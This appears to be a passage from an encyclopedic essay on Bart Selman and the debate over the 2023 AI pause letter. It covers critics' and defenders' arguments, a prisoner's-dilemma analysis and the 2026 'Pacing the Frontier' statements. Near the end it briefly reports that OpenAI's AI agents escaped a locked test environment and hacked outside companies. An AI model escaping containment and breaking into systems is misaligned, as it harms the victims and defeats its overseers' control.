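About a decade earlier, Selman had pointed out in his slides that the techniques behind autonomous weapons have many ordinary uses. The treaty also avoids much of this difficulty, because a limit on the computation in a single training run would leave most of those uses alone. Selman is not known to have made this argument, but it shows how he could have supported the treaty without giving up his earlier objection.

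### The 2024 presentation

In May 2024 Selman gave a presentation, *The State of AI*, to the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation. The slides are mostly about opportunity. He described an "incredible acceleration" in AI since about 2012, first in computer vision, then in translation, decision-making and language. He called large language models a "telescope for the human mind". To show how the field had grown, he noted that major AI conferences were receiving more than 10,000 full submissions, up from about 1,000 a decade earlier.

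He mainly argued that academic researchers needed access to shared resources of the highest quality, both to use AI in science, engineering and health and to develop AI that was "robust, reliable, fair, and safe". He wrote that there was clear evidence that larger neural networks perform better when they also have more high-quality data, but that companies had developed the leading systems, such as GPT-4, and controlled them. He suggested national systems with names like "ScienceGPT" and "EngineeringGPT", and raised public-private partnerships as a possible way to provide them.

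On safety, Selman's plan called for research programmes to pay particular attention to ethics, interpretability and compatibility with human needs. He did not mention extinction, a pause or a treaty in the slides, and he ended by calling AI a "unique nationwide opportunity to accelerate science and engineering". The omission of a pause is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. The board helps set policy for a major funder of research, so a talk about research investment suited the audience, and the slides don't record everything he said.

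The request for shared resources closely matches the one in the AAAI leaders' letter. Whether it conflicts with the treaty depends on what a national "ScienceGPT" would be. There would be no conflict if the government bought researchers access to existing models or trained specialised ones of modest size. But training new models to compete with the largest commercial ones would require the kind of training runs the treaty was meant to limit, and a falling limit would make this harder every year. Selman's own point that larger networks perform better is a reason to train the larger models.

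He also told the board that other countries would "certainly" strengthen their research in the same way. Governments often use that argument to justify moving faster, whereas seven months earlier he had worried about the rush to build more capable systems. He may have been worried about companies in 2023 and wanted public research to catch up with them in 2024. A joint laboratory like the one in the treaty proposal could have provided some of the shared resources. He did not tell the board how public laboratories would avoid joining the race.

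### Activity in 2025

Selman later served on the panel behind AAAI's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the 24 panellists worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 under Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president. They covered 17 topics and received survey responses from 475 AI researchers. Like the 2009 panel's report, this one was a collective work, so it is a poor guide to Selman's own opinions.

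He also took part in a public discussion of AI's direction and its effects on society with Yolanda Gil, his co-chair on the 20-year research roadmap, and two other researchers. Griffin (2025), in *AI's Path Forward*, summarised its theme as a "great juncture" that brought both excitement and responsibility. Griffin was describing the whole discussion, not Selman's contribution specifically.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes well beyond the institute's 2023 request. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It is unclear whether Selman signed it.

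## The objections that a pause was unworkable or alarmist

Some critics of the pause letter thought nobody could make the laboratories stop. Others thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted from harm AI was already causing. The replies came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its president, Max Tegmark, and Yoshua Bengio, not from Selman.

### Who would enforce it?

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who runs Landing AI, called the proposal "a terrible idea". Kahn reported that Ng told his Twitter followers a moratorium was unrealistic unless governments enforced it. He opposed government enforcement because governments would be halting a technology they did not understand, which would harm competition and set a bad precedent. He also pointed to new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food. That last point is the weakest, since FLI's proposal left existing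 systems alone and would have delayed only the benefits that needed a more powerful model.

His point about enforcement is harder to answer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, Selman's university, objected that rival laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The table gives one laboratory's payoffs. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

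| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory trains | 5 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the laboratory gets 3 by pausing too, or 5 by training and taking the lead. If the rival trains, the laboratory gets 0 by pausing and falling behind, or 1 by training and staying in the race. Training is better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both train and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

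If a government fined any laboratory that kept training, and the fine was worth more than two points, pausing would become the better choice in both columns. But the government would need legal authority, a definition of the forbidden training run and a way to detect one, and FLI had not worked out any of these in the letter. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell professor of digital and information law, made a similar complaint in a report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH. He thought a pause was a good idea but called the letter vague and said it did not address the regulatory problems seriously.

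### FLI's case that a pause could work

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute stressed how few organisations could train the systems in question. A handful of laboratories can negotiate more easily than hundreds and watch each other more closely, but they still face the dilemma, which can arise between just two of them.

FLI also disputed the payoffs, arguing that nobody "wins" by developing AI that is extremely powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. If a laboratory agreed, and valued a lead gained that way at 2 instead of 5, it would no longer have a reason to break a pause that its rivals were keeping. It would still train if it expected them to cheat, because 1 is better than 0, so the laboratories would need trust but not fines. This is a good argument for a public, verifiable commitment, but only if the companies really thought the next training run was that dangerous,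 and their behaviour in 2023 suggests that they did not.

FLI responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for them to do so. This is plausible, but FLI had also conceded that the safety work would take longer than six months, and a longer pause would have given rivals more time to catch up.

FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, saying that the rules biologists agreed on there had led to huge progress in biotechnology. Selman had been more doubtful about the comparison in his slides.

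Tegmark answered differently in a September 2023 interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites, and that his "key goal" had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success.

If that was the aim, the objection that a pause was unworkable is much weaker. But Tegmark said this after the pause had failed to happen, when it was the most convenient explanation, and the letter itself asked for a real halt. He also came close to accepting Kreps's diagnosis when he said, according to the Guardian, that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

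He was more specific about enforcement than FLI had been in March. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. An AI company that could not yet meet the standard would have to wait, so the riskiest projects would pause without a general moratorium. Governments could also monitor the very large computing facilities that such projects need, which he said were visible from space, and require chip makers to know who their big customers were. These proposals partly address Grimmelmann's objection.

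Tegmark thought people exaggerated the problem of China. He said its government had been stricter with its technology companies than the United States had, and had its own reasons to fear a company building a superintelligence. He proposed that each government first control its own companies and then negotiate with the others. He admitted that relying on computing power had a drawback, because developers would eventually find ways to build equally capable systems with far less hardware. That hardly matters over six months but would matter a great deal for a permanent limit.

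### Did the letter feed hype?

Four researchers whose work the letter cited rejected it within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations.

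They had two main complaints, one about where the danger comes from and the other about FLI. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a passage reposted by Axbom (2023), the four called FLI a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed the letter.

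The harms Bender listed on Twitter included concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, polluted information and heavy energy use. None of these requires AI to become more intelligent than people. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. He worried more that existing models would make costly or dangerous mistakes once developers connected them to the internet, and a halt to training new models would not have prevented that.

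These critics were not defending the race to build larger models, and Bender pointed out that she and her co-authors had warned against it in 2020. She and FLI disagreed about why the race was dangerous, and their different reasons lead to different regulation. A regulator worried about losing control of AI would test the next model before its release, while one worried about exploitation would inspect the firms that label data for the current one.

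FLI replied that people could work on both present and future harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. That defends its record but does not fully answer the complaint about attention, since politicians and journalists have limited time. Neither side offered a measurement of whether talk of future risks drew attention away from present ones.

Bengio's reply is more persuasive, partly because he conceded so much. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed the letter to alert the public and probably would not have signed it a year earlier. Progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and machines could now pass for people in conversation. He feared that someone would use them to manipulate public opinion, that power would concentrate in a few hands, and that commercial competition would make companies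 abandon openness and caution.

Asked if the letter was too alarmist, Bengio said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought the likely danger was people misusing such tools and their successors, through malice or ignorance. He distanced himself from longtermism and wrote that harm to people alive today was much more tangible than distant risks, but he thought society should weigh every risk by its size and probability. On whether the effort was futile, he compared the letter to efforts against climate change, which he considered worth making even when they fall short.

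This is a good defence of Bengio's signature but a weaker one of FLI's text. FLI had asked in the letter whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, but Bengio largely defended the more modest fears about misuse. He also said other signatories might not share his answers.

Later events have weakened part of the hype objection. The four researchers had described "powerful digital minds" as imagined. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the letter. The argument about present harms is unaffected, because it did not depend on AI remaining weak.

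### Signatories who had the same doubts

Many signatories agreed with some of these criticisms. Struckman and Kupiec, who found little hope of a pause among early signatories, had written to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the main signatories' names could give the letter public impact.

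Contributors shared the view that AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give cautious people inside the companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" and guessed that they had slowed a little. Others wanted to push regulators into action or to get the public's attention. Their fears also varied. Moshe Vardi said "doomsday is not upon us", while James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

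The sample is small and self-selected, and it leaves out researchers who shared the signatories' worries but refused to sign. People with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. The paper shows what signing could mean, but it does not name Selman, so it cannot establish what he meant by it.

Some signatories and some critics had similar doubts about the letter. Murray reported that Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day even though he doubted that anyone could implement a real pause. A fellow computer scientist there, who had spent five or six years studying how to interpret language models, declined to sign because he wanted the letter to include more about concrete dangers and workable plans.

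### Feasibility in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories returned to the problem of enforcement in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (AI that does AI research). It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

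akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a launch-day copy of the list, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The statement was by company employees, so it isn't evidence about academics such as Selman.

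The signatories accepted much of what the critics had said in 2023. They described Kreps's dilemma, writing that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and said that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They also turned to government, which Ng had said a moratorium would require, though he had opposed the idea. Some people who wanted more restraint found the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "softpedaling", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

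OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It did so without waiting for other laboratories, which shows that a company will sometimes accept the drawbacks of a partial pause when the danger is concrete and affects it directly.

In September, Amodei went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Other major developers backed him, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found policymakers still divided. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", a worse reception than Tegmark's optimism in 2023 had suggested.

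A pause has more support inside the laboratories than it had in 2023, but in some ways it would be harder to arrange. Axios reported that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, which raises the cost of stopping. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with the leading models. If that continues, it weakens FLI's argument that only a few actors need to agree.
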